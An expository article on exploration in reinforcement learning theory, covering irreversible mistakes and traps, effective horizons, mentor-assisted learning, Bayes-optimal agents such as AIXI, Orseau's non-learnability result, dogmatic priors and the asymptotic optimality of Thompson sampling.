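# Exploration in reinforcement learning: safety, long horizons and asking an expert

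## Exploration, horizons and mistakes that cannot be undone

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by acting and receiving rewards instead of by studying correct answers. The agent starts out without knowing which actions earn rewards, so it has to try some of them. Exploration means taking an action to learn what it does, even though the agent currently expects another action to be better. Exploitation means taking the action that looks best now. Much of the theory treats the balance between the two as a matter of efficiency, in which each trial gives up a little reward for a little knowledge. That works only if the agent can continue after each trial. A robot helicopter that learns by trying out its controls may crash on an early attempt and be unable to learn any more.

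### A robot and two rooms

A simple example can introduce the terms used in this section. A robot is in a room with a door to a second room. At every step it takes an action, either staying where it is or going through the door. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent (here, the robot), then returns an observation (which room the robot is in) and a reward, a number between 0 and 1. The reward is 0.5 if the step ends in the first room. If it ends in the second room, the reward is 1 in one version of the environment, world A, and 0 in another, world B. The robot does not know which world it is in. For now, the door opens from both sides.

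A policy is a rule that gives the agent's next action, or the probabilities of its actions, from its history so far. "Stay for ten steps, then go through, and come back if the reward is 0" is a policy. To compare policies that run for ever, researchers discount: they multiply the reward at step k by a weight γ_k, and choose weights with a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, γ_k = γ^k for some constant γ a little below 1. Write Γ_t for the sum of the weights from step t on. The value of a policy at step t is then

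V = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + γ_{t+2} r_{t+2} + …],

where E stands for the expected amount and r for the rewards. Dividing by Γ_t keeps the value between 0 and 1. Staying in the first room for ever has value 0.5. Living in the second room has value 1 in world A and 0 in world B.

Regret is the reward an agent loses relative to a stated benchmark, usually the policy that someone who knew the environment would follow. A robot that never leaves the first room has a regret of 0.5 in world A and none in world B. Many papers leave out discounting and count the total loss over T steps. If that total grows more slowly than T, the average loss per step goes to zero, and theorists say the agent learns the environment. If it grows in proportion to T ("linear regret"), the agent keeps losing reward at a constant rate.

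The robot may also assign a probability to each world. This probability is called the prior before the robot has seen anything, and the posterior after it has some experience. Bayes' rule computes the posterior by multiplying each world's prior by the probability of the data in that world, then rescaling the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose the prior for world A is 0.2. After a hundred steps in the first room, the probability is still 0.2, because the rewards there are the same in both worlds. One step in the second room changes it to 1 or 0.

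A robot that takes that one step to look, and returns if it finds a reward of 0, gets a value of 1 in world A and 0.5γ in world B. A robot that never looks gets 0.5. With γ = 0.99, looking has the higher expected value if the prior probability of world A exceeds about 1%.

### The effective horizon

Discounting makes distant rewards count for little, and the effective horizon measures how distant they have to be. The definition, as Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, write it, is

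H_t(ε) = min{k : Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε}.

The effective horizon is the smallest number of steps after which at most a fraction ε of the remaining discount weight is left. With geometric discounting, the fraction left after k steps, Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t, equals γ^k, so the horizon is log ε / log γ, rounded up, and is the same at every step. For ε = 0.01, the horizon is 44 steps when γ is 0.9, 459 steps when γ is 0.99 and 4,603 steps when γ is 0.999.

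Other weights give a horizon that lengthens with age. For example, *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) mentions the weights e^(−√t)/√t, under which the horizon grows roughly as the square root of t. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) credits the notion of an effective horizon to 2014 work by Lattimore and Hutter. *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (2023) uses the same term for a different quantity, a measure of how hard a decision problem is to solve.

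### Random actions and optimism

The simplest way to explore is ε-greedy. At each step the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε (a separate number from the ε of the horizon), and otherwise takes the action that looks best. With ε = 0.01 and two actions, the robot goes through the door by chance about once in 200 steps. If it is in world B, it returns, and then goes through the door again at the same rate for as long as ε stays at 0.01. Designers therefore often let ε shrink over time, but Cohen and colleagues point out that with ε = 1/t at step t, the agent may never learn about features of an environment that appear only at very rare moments.

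An optimistic agent explores more purposefully. It assumes that whatever it does not know well is good, and goes to see. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) describes the algorithm R-MAX as adding a bonus equal to the largest possible reward to every transition that the agent does not yet know well enough. UCRL2, from *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010), applies optimism statistically. It uses the data so far to build the set of all environments that remain plausible, picks the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows a nearly optimal policy for it. It repeats these steps once it has taken some action in some state as many times in the current round as in all earlier rounds combined. The agent collects the reward if its optimistic guess was right; otherwise the new data remove that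 guess from the plausible set. Our robot, run this way, soon walks through the door. In world B, it loses half a unit of reward on the first visit, plus whatever it loses on the repeat visits it needs to be statistically sure.

### What the guarantees assume

UCRL2 comes with a proof, and the proof shows where the danger enters. It concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), environments with a set of states in which the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. With S states, A actions and probability at least 1 − δ, the regret after T steps is at most

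34 · D · S · √(A · T · log(T/δ)).

This grows more slowly than T, so the agent learns. The bound also depends on the diameter D, the expected number of steps that the best route takes between the two states that are hardest to connect. If the door between the rooms sticks, so that each attempt to come back succeeds with probability q, the diameter is 1/q, and one look at the second room in world B loses the agent 0.5/q units of reward on average. That is half a unit when q = 1 and 50 units when q = 0.01. When q = 0, the diameter is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. Jaksch and colleagues remark that a finite diameter "seems necessary" for any interesting bound, since exploring may take the agent into a bad part of the environment from which it needs up to D steps to return.

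An environment is ergodic if every state can be reached from every other state, so that, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it, "any mistake can be forgiven eventually". (Jaksch and colleagues call such an MDP "communicating" and reserve "ergodic" for the stricter case in which every policy eventually visits every state.) *Transfer in Reinforcement Learning via Regret Bounds for Learning Agents* (2022), for example, explicitly assumes that the agent can always recover from a wrong action. *Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) handles an infinite diameter by confining the analysis to the states among which the agent can move freely. *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) still assumes that every state can be reached from every other.

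Moldovan and Abbeel object that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration had taken place. They give the example of a skier who avoids a slope because no lift runs back up from the valley. The valley is a trap, meaning a set of states that the agent cannot leave and from which it cannot reach good reward. A door that locks behind the robot breaks ergodicity in both world A and world B, but the second room is a trap only in world B, because in world A the robot can still reach good reward. Ryabko and Hutter (2008), in *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence*, use this distinction to weaken the ergodicity assumption. They call an environment recoverable if the best long-run average reward is still attainable after any finite sequence of actions, even if the agent cannot return to its starting state.

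Ergodicity is one of three assumptions that keep fatal mistakes out of the theory. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, name the other two, which are that actions do not affect later inputs and that the agent can be reset. For example, a wrong weather forecast does not change tomorrow's weather, and a player who loses a match begins the next one from the starting position. Some theorists get the effect of a reset through how they define regret. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes a definition that compares the agent, in each stretch of time, with the best it could do from the state its own past actions led to. An agent that has fallen into a trap then scores well from that point on, because the optimal policy would do no better from inside the trap.

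*REVERSAL-BENCH* (Shaik and Venkataraman, 2026) tests in simulation how working algorithms perform without resets. It uses an adjustable setting that makes errors harder to repair while keeping the goal reachable. In one task, a robot arm moves an object across a table, and the setting brings the target closer to the edge. As the target neared the edge, the share of test runs in which the object was irretrievably lost rose from 10% to 95% for arms that learned without resets. It stayed at zero for arms that learned with resets. A second version of the task added a shelf below the edge, from which the arm could retrieve the object. The shelf almost guaranteed that there would be no losses, but the object left the table just as often, so the versions differed in whether the arm could recover from the mistake, not in how often it made it. Methods built for learning without resets failed in a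 similar way in a simpler navigation task. One method that plans with a learned model eventually found a fast route past the hazard, but it also got stuck while exploring. The hazards were deliberately placed close to the useful route, so the percentages do not carry over to other tasks.

### The one-way door

If the door locks behind the robot, leaving is irreversible. Staying gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Leaving gives a reward of 1 per step forever in world A and 0 per step forever in world B.

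Under any policy, random or not, the robot behaves identically in both worlds until it leaves, because its rewards are the same in both while it stays. Let x be the average share of the discount weight that falls after the robot leaves. A robot that leaves at once has x = 1, and one that never leaves has x = 0.

- In world A the value is 0.5(1 − x) + x. The best possible is 1, so the regret is 0.5(1 − x).
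- In world B the value is 0.5(1 − x). The best possible is 0.5, so the regret is 0.5x.

The two regrets add up to 0.5 whatever x is, so the regret is at least 0.25 in at least one of the worlds. Tossing a coin at the first step and leaving on heads gives exactly 0.25 in both, and no policy has a better worst case. This result does not depend on γ, so making the agent more patient does not help. Without discounting, the same sum over T steps gives a regret of at least T/4 in one world, which grows linearly with T. Kosoy gives a harsher pair of environments. In one, action a pays 1 and action b leads into a trap, and in the other the two actions are swapped. The agent has no action that is safe in both, and its first choice may trap it permanently.

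Both standard ways of exploring fail here. The optimistic robot leaves early and is lost if the world is B. The ε-greedy robot with ε = 0.01 leaves by accident with probability 0.005 per step, so its chance of still being in the first room after n steps is 0.995^n, which falls below one half after 139 steps and below 1% after 1,000. Shaik and Venkataraman give the general form. The chance of having avoided a trap is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step, and this product goes to zero if the risk per step stays above some fixed positive number. If ε shrinks as 1/t, the robot tends to leave later but still leaves eventually. With ε = 1/t², it has a 36% chance of never leaving in either world, but that chance should be 0 in world A and 100% in world B. No schedule can produce that difference, because the first room is the same in both worlds.

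A prior gives the robot a basis for choosing. If it assigns probability w to world A, leaving has an expected value of w, so it should leave when w exceeds 0.5. The threshold was about 1% with the two-way door, and the lock alone raises it to 50%. The arithmetic above still applies, however. A robot with w = 0.9 leaves with an expected regret of 0.05 under its prior, but if the world is B it loses the full 0.5. The robot can't improve its prior by waiting, and although stepping through the door would reveal which world it is in, it would then have no decision left to make.

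An agent can do better with outside information. Suppose a witness who has seen the second room reports which world the robot is in, and is right nine times in ten. A robot that obeys the report has a regret of 0.05 in both world A and world B, a fifth of the lowest worst-case regret it could achieve alone. Kosoy concludes that traps make prior knowledge of the environment indispensable, and that people can supply it either by writing it into a formal specification or by being available to help while the agent learns. A person or trusted policy in the second role is called a mentor. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) proves that with a mentor, and under further assumptions, sublinear regret is possible even when some moves are irreversible.

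### Three aims

Discussions of exploration often run together three things that one might want from it.

One goal of exploration is to reach a good policy in as few steps as possible. Performance along the way does not count, which is reasonable in a simulator, where crashes do no harm. Another goal is to perform well while learning, which is measured by regret. Jaksch and colleagues distinguish the two goals and quantify the difference. R-MAX and a similar older algorithm have guarantees on how soon the agent becomes nearly optimal. These guarantees translate into a regret that grows at best as T^(2/3) over T steps, whereas UCRL2 achieves roughly √T.

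The remaining aim is never to cause irreparable harm, and low regret in the usual sense does not guarantee this. Plaut and colleagues observe that an agent can make arbitrarily many and arbitrarily severe mistakes as long as its average loss per step goes to zero. An agent that makes 1,000 mistakes in a million steps has an error rate of only 0.1%, but if each mistake carries a 1% chance of irreparable harm, the chance of avoiding such harm throughout is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Plaut and colleagues therefore multiply the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, instead of adding up rewards as the usual theory does. They require the total risk beyond the mentor's own to go to zero, which is much stricter than requiring the average loss to do so.

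The three aims conflict at the one-way door. Leaving at once is the fastest way to learn which world the robot is in. The best choice for doing well while learning depends on which world that is, which the robot does not know. If the robot stays forever, it is certain to avoid the trap, but it learns nothing and, in world A, gets only half the attainable reward at every step.

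## Why exploring for a full horizon defeats long-term planning

The robot at the one-way door could not learn safely because its only informative action was irreversible. Even when every action can be undone, exploration can sacrifice too much reward if learning takes long enough. Some plans yield reward only once they are complete. Someone who digs a well gets nothing until they reach water, and if they stop a metre short, they have learned only that the ground is dry to that depth. To find out whether such a plan works, an agent has to carry it out to the end, and meanwhile it gives up the reward it could have earned elsewhere. Discounting makes this worse because it greatly reduces the value of the late reward the agent hopes for but barely reduces the value of the early reward it gives up.

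### What a trial costs

Take the two rooms again, with a door that opens both ways. Staying in the first room still pays 0.5 per step. The second room now pays nothing for the first n steps, and the robot has to remain there throughout to find out what happens next. With probability p, the room then starts to pay 1 per step for ever. Otherwise it never pays, and the robot goes back to the first room. The n steps carry a share 1 − γ^n of the discount weight and earn nothing, so the value of making the trial is

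γ^n · [p · 1 + (1 − p) · 0.5] = γ^n · (1 + p)/2.

Staying is worth 0.5, so the trial is worth making only if p > 1/γ^n − 1. With γ = 0.99, the numbers are as follows.

| Length of the trial | Share of the future left afterwards | Probability of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 step | 99% | 1% |
| 10 steps | 90% | 11% |
| 30 steps | 74% | 35% |
| 50 steps | 61% | 65% |
| 68 steps | 50.5% | 98% |
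| 69 steps | just under 50% | more than 100% |
| 299 steps | just under 5% | more than 100% |

The middle column also gives the value of the trial when success is certain, because success gives the maximum reward of 1. From 69 steps on, this value is below 0.5, so the robot is better off staying where it is even if it knows that the plan will work. At 299 steps, the effective horizon for ε = 0.05, guaranteed success is worth less than a tenth of what the robot gets by staying.

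The 299-step trial looks better if you add up rewards without discounting. The robot gives up about 150 units of reward during the trial, but if the trial succeeds, it earns an extra 0.5 per step and makes up the loss after another 299 steps. The robot turns the trial down because, at γ = 0.99, it hardly counts those later steps.

Making the robot more patient helps with any particular plan. With γ = 0.999, the 299-step trial uses up 26% of the future, and the robot should try it if the chance of success is above about 35%. But the effective horizon is now 2,995 steps, and testing a plan of that length again uses up 95% of the future. Whatever γ is, testing a plan as long as the effective horizon uses up nearly all of the agent's future.

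Long trials are a poor choice for an agent that already does fairly well, but they can be worthwhile when the alternative is poor. If the first room gave a reward of only 0.01 per step, a robot with γ = 0.99 would give up little reward by exploring, and the 299-step trial would be worth making if its chance of success were above about 19%.

The robot loses less by exploring if it receives some reward during the trial. Suppose the second room gives c per step during the trial instead of nothing. The robot then loses 0.5 − c multiplied by the share of the future that the trial uses up. If c is 0.5, it loses nothing, and any chance of success justifies the trial. When the trial is long, even a c slightly below 0.5 is a problem. For 299 steps, c has to be at least 0.474 even if success is certain, and with c = 0.49 the robot needs a 38% chance of success. The same rule applies if a mentor acts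 in the agent's place for a full horizon, as in some methods described later, so the loss depends on how much less reward the mentor gets than the agent would have.

An early sign of failure can also help. If the robot can tell after 10 steps whether a 50-step trial will succeed, it can abandon a trial that will fail, and the probability of success it needs falls from 65% to 31%. The sign makes no difference for the 299-step trial, because the reward is still just as far away.

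### When the horizon grows with age

One might hope that an agent could avoid the problem by looking further ahead as it gets older. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow for this, and they remark that people, too, generally become less short-sighted with age. One of their examples uses the weights

γ_t = 1/(t(t+1)) = 1/t − 1/(t+1).

If we add up these weights from step t on, everything cancels except the first term, so Γ_t = 1/t. The share of that total left after k steps is t/(t + k), which falls to 0.1 when k = 9t. In the notation of the previous section, H_t(0.1) = 9t.

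A full trial lasts nine times as long as the agent has lived when the trial begins. A trial that starts at step 100 ends at about step 1,000. If the agent then starts another, that one ends at about step 10,000. After each trial, the agent has spent nine tenths of its life so far on that trial.

Under these weights, a short trial takes up less of the agent's future as the agent ages. Ten steps take up half of the future's weight at step 10, about 1% at step 1,000 and 0.01% at step 100,000. An old agent can therefore keep checking whether some short plan has started to work, and lose little each time. Age doesn't help it test plans as long as its horizon, because the horizon grows with age and such plans still take up the same share of the future.

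A horizon that grows more slowly is less of a problem. Under the weights e^(−√t)/√t from the previous section, the horizon for ε = 0.05 is roughly 6√t. This is about 600 steps at step 10,000 and about 6,000 steps at step one million, or 6% and 0.6% of the agent's life so far. Each trial still covers 95% of the total weight the agent gives to future rewards at that moment, but the trials can take up a shrinking fraction of its life.

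### Why a reward maximiser stops exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent maximises expected value under its current beliefs about the environment. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI assigns a prior probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, with higher probabilities for simpler environments. No computer could run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a theoretical ideal.

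A Bayes-optimal agent needs no separate rule for exploration, because it explores when the information is worth more to it than the reward it gives up, as in the table above. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) counts this as an advantage over bonuses for novelty, and adds that AIXI stops exploring on its own once it is sufficiently certain about its environment.

This certainty may come from the prior instead of from experience. Suppose the robot gives a 10-step trial a 5% chance of success. It needs at least 11% to try, so it stays in the first room, where its beliefs about the second room never change. If the second room would in fact have been rewarding, then at every step from then on the best available value is 0.90 and the robot gets 0.5. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, point out that a Bayesian agent can fail to be optimal in this way even when it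 considers only finitely many deterministic environments and gives each a positive probability.

Experience does not necessarily fix this, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. The agent has two actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives a reward of 0 before some step i and 1 from then on. The agent does not know i, and action 1 may never give a reward. The prior assigns probability 1/2 to that last case and probability 1/(2(i+1)(i+2)) to each i = 0, 1, 2, ..., which is 1/4 for i = 0 and 1/12 for i = 1.

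At step 0, the agent can try action 1 once. With probability 1/4 it gets a reward of 1 and can have the same reward for ever. Otherwise it gets nothing for one step and goes back to action 0. The value is

0.25 · 1 + 0.75 · 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.5875,

compared with 0.5 for never trying. So a Bayes-optimal agent has to explore early in its life.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every i up to 100. The later ones had a combined prior probability of 1/204, so after rescaling, the probability of "never" is 102/103. Consider another try at any later step. If action 1 never pays, the agent loses a step and gets at most 0.9 · 0.5 = 0.45. If action 1 does pay at some point, the agent gets at most 1. The value of trying again is therefore at most

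(102/103) · 0.45 + (1/103) · 1 ≈ 0.455,

which is less than the 0.5 it gets from action 0. While it takes action 0 it learns nothing about action 1, so the comparison comes out the same at every later step. A failure at step 100 makes the agent stop exploring for good. In fact, the same bound already drops below 0.5 after a failure at step 9. If action 1 starts to pay at step 150, the agent never finds out and earns half of what it could.

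The agent's choice is correct by its own standard. After the failure at step 100, it gives less than a 1% chance that action 1 will ever yield a reward, so it expects to lose more reward by testing the action again than it would gain. *From AGI to ASI* explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent has a higher expected reward under AIXI's prior, though others may do better in particular environments. Cohen and colleagues even think it is reasonable for an agent to stop exploring where exploration is risky. But an agent that stops has no assurance that it will eventually do well in the environment it is actually in.

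### Orseau's theorem

Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that no fixed prior solves the problem if the agent considers all computable environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a version of the proof based on Orseau's *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). That version relies on trials as long as the horizon.

The proof uses an environment with one safe action, which gives a reward of 0.5, and one exploratory action. If the agent explores at step t, it gets no reward for H_t(1/t) steps, which account for all but a fraction 1/t of its discounted future. With γ = 0.99, that is 459 steps if it explores at step 100 and 688 steps if it explores at step 1,000.

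1. Suppose the Bayes-optimal agent kept exploring for ever. Each time it set out on a trial, its true value would be at most 1/t, which shrinks towards zero.
2. A Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of its own policy correctly. Its own estimate of its value at these moments would therefore also shrink towards zero.
3. The agent has given the true environment some positive prior probability w. The environment is deterministic and so never contradicts its own predictions, which means that this probability never falls below w.
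4. By taking the safe action, the agent can therefore always expect a value of at least w/2. A Bayes-optimal agent would not choose a trial that it expects to be worth less than that.

So the agent explores only finitely often, however small w is, and stops after some step t₀. Another computable environment behaves identically up to t₀ and then changes so that exploring leads to the maximum reward. The agent has the same experience in both environments, since it never takes the action that would tell them apart. In the changed environment, its value stays 0.5 below the best possible from t₀ on. Orseau called this the "good enough effect": the agent settles for its current strategy because it expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains.

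The theorem implies only that, for every prior, a Bayes-optimal agent fails in at least one environment, which may be very improbable under that prior.

### Priors that experience never corrects

A bad prior can do more damage. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) constructs a "dogmatic prior" from any computable policy π, such as "always stay in the first room". The construction uses an environment, here called hell, that looks normal while the agent follows π but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. The dogmatic prior puts weight 1/2 on hell and ε/2 on an ordinary prior over all computable environments.

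While the agent follows π, hell and the ordinary mixture of environments predict the same observations, so no observation changes the probability of hell. It stays at 1/(1 + ε), or about 99% when ε = 0.01. An agent that departs from π can then expect a value of at most ε/(1 + ε), just under 0.01, even if it would get the maximum value outside hell. It therefore keeps following π as long as it expects a value above 0.01 from doing so. The robot in the first room gets 0.5 by following π, so it never touches the door.

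Leike and Hutter analyse several familiar problems in the same way. In a task that gives a reward of 1 for each correctly predicted bit of a sequence, a dogmatic prior can hold AIXI to a policy that gets only every third bit right, while random guessing would get half of them right. In a problem with several slot machines, AIXI may play the same machine forever, as long as its average reward is above zero. Under one prior, doing nothing is almost the most intelligent policy, according to a measure of intelligence that weights environments by that same prior.

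The agent in these cases learns to predict correctly what happens under its own policy, and remains ignorant only about actions it does not take. A program that only predicts a sequence sees the next symbol whatever it predicted, so a poor prior causes a limited number of extra errors, but an agent that chooses actions may avoid the ones that would correct that prior. Leike and Hutter trace the problem to discounting. An agent that discounts future rewards has to start exploiting as soon as possible, before it has explored enough and while it still relies heavily on its prior.

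Leike and Hutter acknowledge that the priors they construct are unnatural, but it is hard to say exactly what a natural prior would be. AIXI's prior favours environments with short programs, and a program's length depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the universal Turing machine that runs it. One proposal is to accept only languages that can be translated easily into some standard language and back. A dogmatic prior with ε = 0.01 can meet this requirement, because one of the two translations needs only 7 extra bits and the other is also short if the policy π is simple. Someone would also have to choose the standard language.

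The theory has two exceptions. The first is an agent with a horizon of a single step. It cares only about the next reward, so the threat of future punishment has no effect, and AIXI does succeed at predicting sequences. The second is an ergodic Markov decision process with finitely many states, where a fixed number of steps is enough to explore everything to a given level of confidence. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* explains that if the horizon keeps growing, this exploration takes up a vanishing share of it, and the Bayes-optimal agent does become optimal. If the horizon is bounded, a dogmatic prior can keep the agent stuck even in this kind of environment. The outcome depends on how long thorough exploration takes relative to the horizon.

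*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) repeats the earlier result that a bad prior can keep AIXI from ever converging to optimal behaviour, and suggests adding exploration on top of the agent's own choices.

### Two definitions of eventual optimality

To say what added exploration should achieve, researchers need a definition of eventual success. Let M be a class of environments, h_{<t} the history before step t, V*_ν(h_{<t}) the best value attainable in environment ν from that point on, and V^π_ν(h_{<t}) the value of the agent's policy π from the same point on. Lattimore and Hutter give two definitions, which Cohen and colleagues state in a form that also covers chance. A policy π is strongly asymptotically optimal if, for every ν in M,

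V*_ν(h_{<t}) − V^π_ν(h_{<t}) → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

It is weakly asymptotically optimal if, for every ν in M,

(1/t) · Σ_{k=1}^{t} [V*_ν(h_{<k}) − V^π_ν(h_{<k})] → 0 as t → ∞, with probability 1.

The strong form requires the gap between the best value and the agent's value to go to zero. The weak form requires only the average gap over the agent's life so far to go to zero, so the agent can keep making serious mistakes forever if they become rare enough. Leike and colleagues also list intermediate versions, in which the gap goes to zero in expectation or in probability.

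A simple policy can satisfy the weak form but not the strong one. Suppose a robot with γ = 0.99 earns a reward of 0.5 per step, except during 29-step trials that earn nothing, which it starts at steps 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 and so on. At the start of each trial, its value is about 0.13 below the best possible. This gap recurs at every trial, so the robot does not satisfy the strong form. But it loses only 14.5 units of reward per trial and makes ten trials in the first million steps, so the average gap over that time is less than 0.0002. The average keeps falling, as the weak form requires.

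Both definitions measure the gap from the agent's current situation, so an agent in a trap counts as optimal, much as it does under the definition of regret that Kosoy describes. Lattimore and Hutter believe this is unavoidable for learning algorithms in non-ergodic environments.

### No deterministic policy is strongly optimal

The main negative result of Lattimore and Hutter concerns the strong form. Their abstract says that no agent can satisfy it, but the theorem is more specific:

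- It covers deterministic policies, which always choose the same action after the same history. The policy does not have to be computable.
- The class M contains all deterministic computable environments.
- The discount weights have to be computable. Their sum must be finite, and some weight must remain after every step, so that the agent never stops caring about the future.

Under these conditions, no policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in M.

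The proof uses two actions, up and down. In the plain environment, up always gives a reward of 0.5 and down always gives 0. If the agent starts a run of down actions long enough to take up a quarter of its discount weight (29 steps when γ = 0.99), its value at that point is at most three quarters of 0.5, or 0.375, while the best possible value is 0.5. Under a strongly optimal policy this gap must shrink to zero, so the agent can make only finitely many such runs, and none after some step T.

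The other environment is the same up to step T. After that, a full run of down actions unlocks a reward of 1 for every further down. An agent that played down from then on would have a value of at least 0.75, even counting the unrewarded run. The policy never completes such a run after T, so it never unlocks the reward. It therefore has the same experience in both environments, and its value in the second always remains at least 0.25 below the best possible.

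Therefore, if a policy keeps making long trials, its value keeps dropping in the plain environment, but if it stops, it misses the reward in the environment that changes later. No schedule of trials avoids both problems, because for any given step, the class contains an environment that changes after it.

Even an agent that knew the environment would have refused the robot's 299-step trial, so an agent that never makes the trial loses nothing under the definition. A run of 29 steps is short enough for the hidden reward to be worth having and long enough for each trial to lower the agent's value by a fixed amount. Shorter trials would lower it less, but in some environments the agent learns nothing without a longer run. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* states that an agent must explore infinitely often for an entire effective horizon to be asymptotically optimal. The agent doesn't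 need to explore beyond the horizon, because rewards there add almost nothing to its value.

The result does not cover smaller classes of environments. A finite class has only finitely many hypotheses to rule out, so exploration can end. Sunehag and Hutter describe an optimistic agent that eventually acts optimally at every step in such a class.

It does not cover random policies either. An agent that explores at step t with probability 1/t explores about 14 times in the first million steps and never stops exploring, yet its chance of exploring at any given step goes to zero. Value is an expectation, so a trial the agent is very unlikely to make hardly lowers it. A deterministic policy cannot do this, because at each step it either explores or does not. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) uses this kind of randomness in an agent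 called Inq, which satisfies the strong form in all computable environments if its horizon is bounded. Inq decides again at each step whether to continue a trial, because if it committed to long trials, its value would fall sharply every time it began one.

### When even the weak form fails

Since the weak form allows rare mistakes, a deterministic policy might still satisfy it, depending on how fast the horizon grows. Lattimore and Hutter prove that no deterministic policy is even weakly asymptotically optimal with the weights 1/(t(t+1)), under which a full trial takes up most of the agent's life.

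The proof has the same structure as before, with runs of *down* from step t to step 2t, which take up about half of the future. To show that the result holds even when trials don't lose much reward, let *down* give a reward of 0.25 per step instead of 0, while *up* still gives 0.5. During the first half of each run, the agent's value is at least 1/16 below the best possible value. By the end of the run, that period makes up a quarter of the agent's life, so the average gap is at least 1/64. If such runs occur infinitely often, the average gap keeps returning to at least 1/64 and cannot go to zero. If they occur only finitely often, there is an environment in which a later run would have unlocked a reward of 1, and the agent stays at least 1/8 below the best possible value.

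*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports Lattimore's later, more general result that a deterministic policy can be weakly asymptotically optimal in all deterministic computable environments only if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age. The weights e^(−√t)/√t meet this condition, as does geometric discounting, whose horizon is constant.

For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter also describe a policy that succeeds. The agent keeps a list of all deterministic computable environments and usually acts optimally for the first one consistent with its history. At step t, with probability 1/t, it starts a burst of exploration that lasts log t steps, choosing each action by a coin toss. The bursts grow long enough to cover any fixed horizon, but they also become rarer, so they take up a vanishing fraction of the agent's time. Eventually one burst follows the whole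 of the best plan, and if the agent's current model is wrong about that plan, the agent discards the model.

This takes a very long time. If the logarithm is natural, bursts reach 299 steps only around step 10^130, and a burst of coin tosses follows one particular 299-step plan with probability about 1 in 10^90. No computer can run the policy either, because no algorithm can find the first environment on the list that fits the history. Lattimore and Hutter show that this is to be expected of deterministic policies, because for any computable one there is a computable environment that gives a reward of 1 for every action except the one the policy chooses. They also concede that in practice people usually care about how an agent behaves much sooner. The agents in the next section, Thompson sampling, BayesExp and Inq, choose their trials less blindly but also have to keep exploring for long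 stretches.

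## What a guarantee of optimality in every environment costs

A Bayes-optimal agent can settle on a mediocre policy and never discover a better one. The remedy is to make it explore more than its own estimate of future reward would justify. Researchers have built three agents that do this and proved that each becomes optimal, in one sense or another, in every computable environment. The agents differ in when they explore again, but none can permanently rule out further exploration. Because they keep trying everything, they also keep trying actions that could destroy them.

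### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling was introduced in 1933 for problems like choosing between several slot machines. The agent draws a world model at random, with each model's chance equal to its posterior probability, and acts as if that model were true. Leike and colleagues adapted the method to general environments, where a single step is often too short to test anything. Their agent follows the optimal policy for the sampled model for a whole effective horizon, H_t(ε_t) steps, before drawing again. ε_t shrinks towards zero, so each stretch covers nearly all of the discounted future.

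Cohen and colleagues explain intuitively why this works. The posterior probability of the true environment never goes to zero, so the agent keeps sampling that environment and becomes familiar with the optimal policy. If a false model predicts that another policy would do even better, the agent eventually samples that model and tests the policy, and the result refutes the model.

Suppose the robot at the one-way door gives a 20% probability to world A, where the second room pays 1 per step. A Bayes-optimal robot leaves only if that probability is above 50%, so it stays in the first room forever. A Thompson-sampling robot leaves the first time it draws world A. Staying teaches it nothing, so the chance of drawing A remains 20% each time. The chance that it is still in the first room is 11% after ten draws and about 1% after twenty. If the world is B, leaving puts it in the trap.

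Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean, meaning that the expected gap between the best attainable value and the agent's value goes to zero. The proof covers any countable class of environments, including stochastic ones, and does not limit how fast the horizon may grow.

The agent is not strongly optimal, however, because it commits to the model it has drawn. Leike and colleagues show this with an environment in which one action gives a reward of 0.5 and another leads away from the source of reward. Some models predict a treasure two steps along that path. After the first step, the best action is to turn back, but the agent continues because it is following a model in which the treasure exists. Its value at that moment is at least (γ − γ²)/2 below the best possible, or 0.045 when γ = 0.9. The agent makes infinitely many such trips, so the gap keeps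 recurring. Leike and colleagues expect that drawing a new model at every step would solve the problem, at least under strong assumptions about discounting.

They also leave open whether Thompson sampling is weakly optimal. Weak optimality is hard to compare with optimality in mean, because optimality in mean limits the probability of serious mistakes, whereas weak optimality limits the share of time they take up. Among later papers, *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* and Cohen and colleagues list Thompson sampling as weakly optimal, but Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, claims only optimality in mean.

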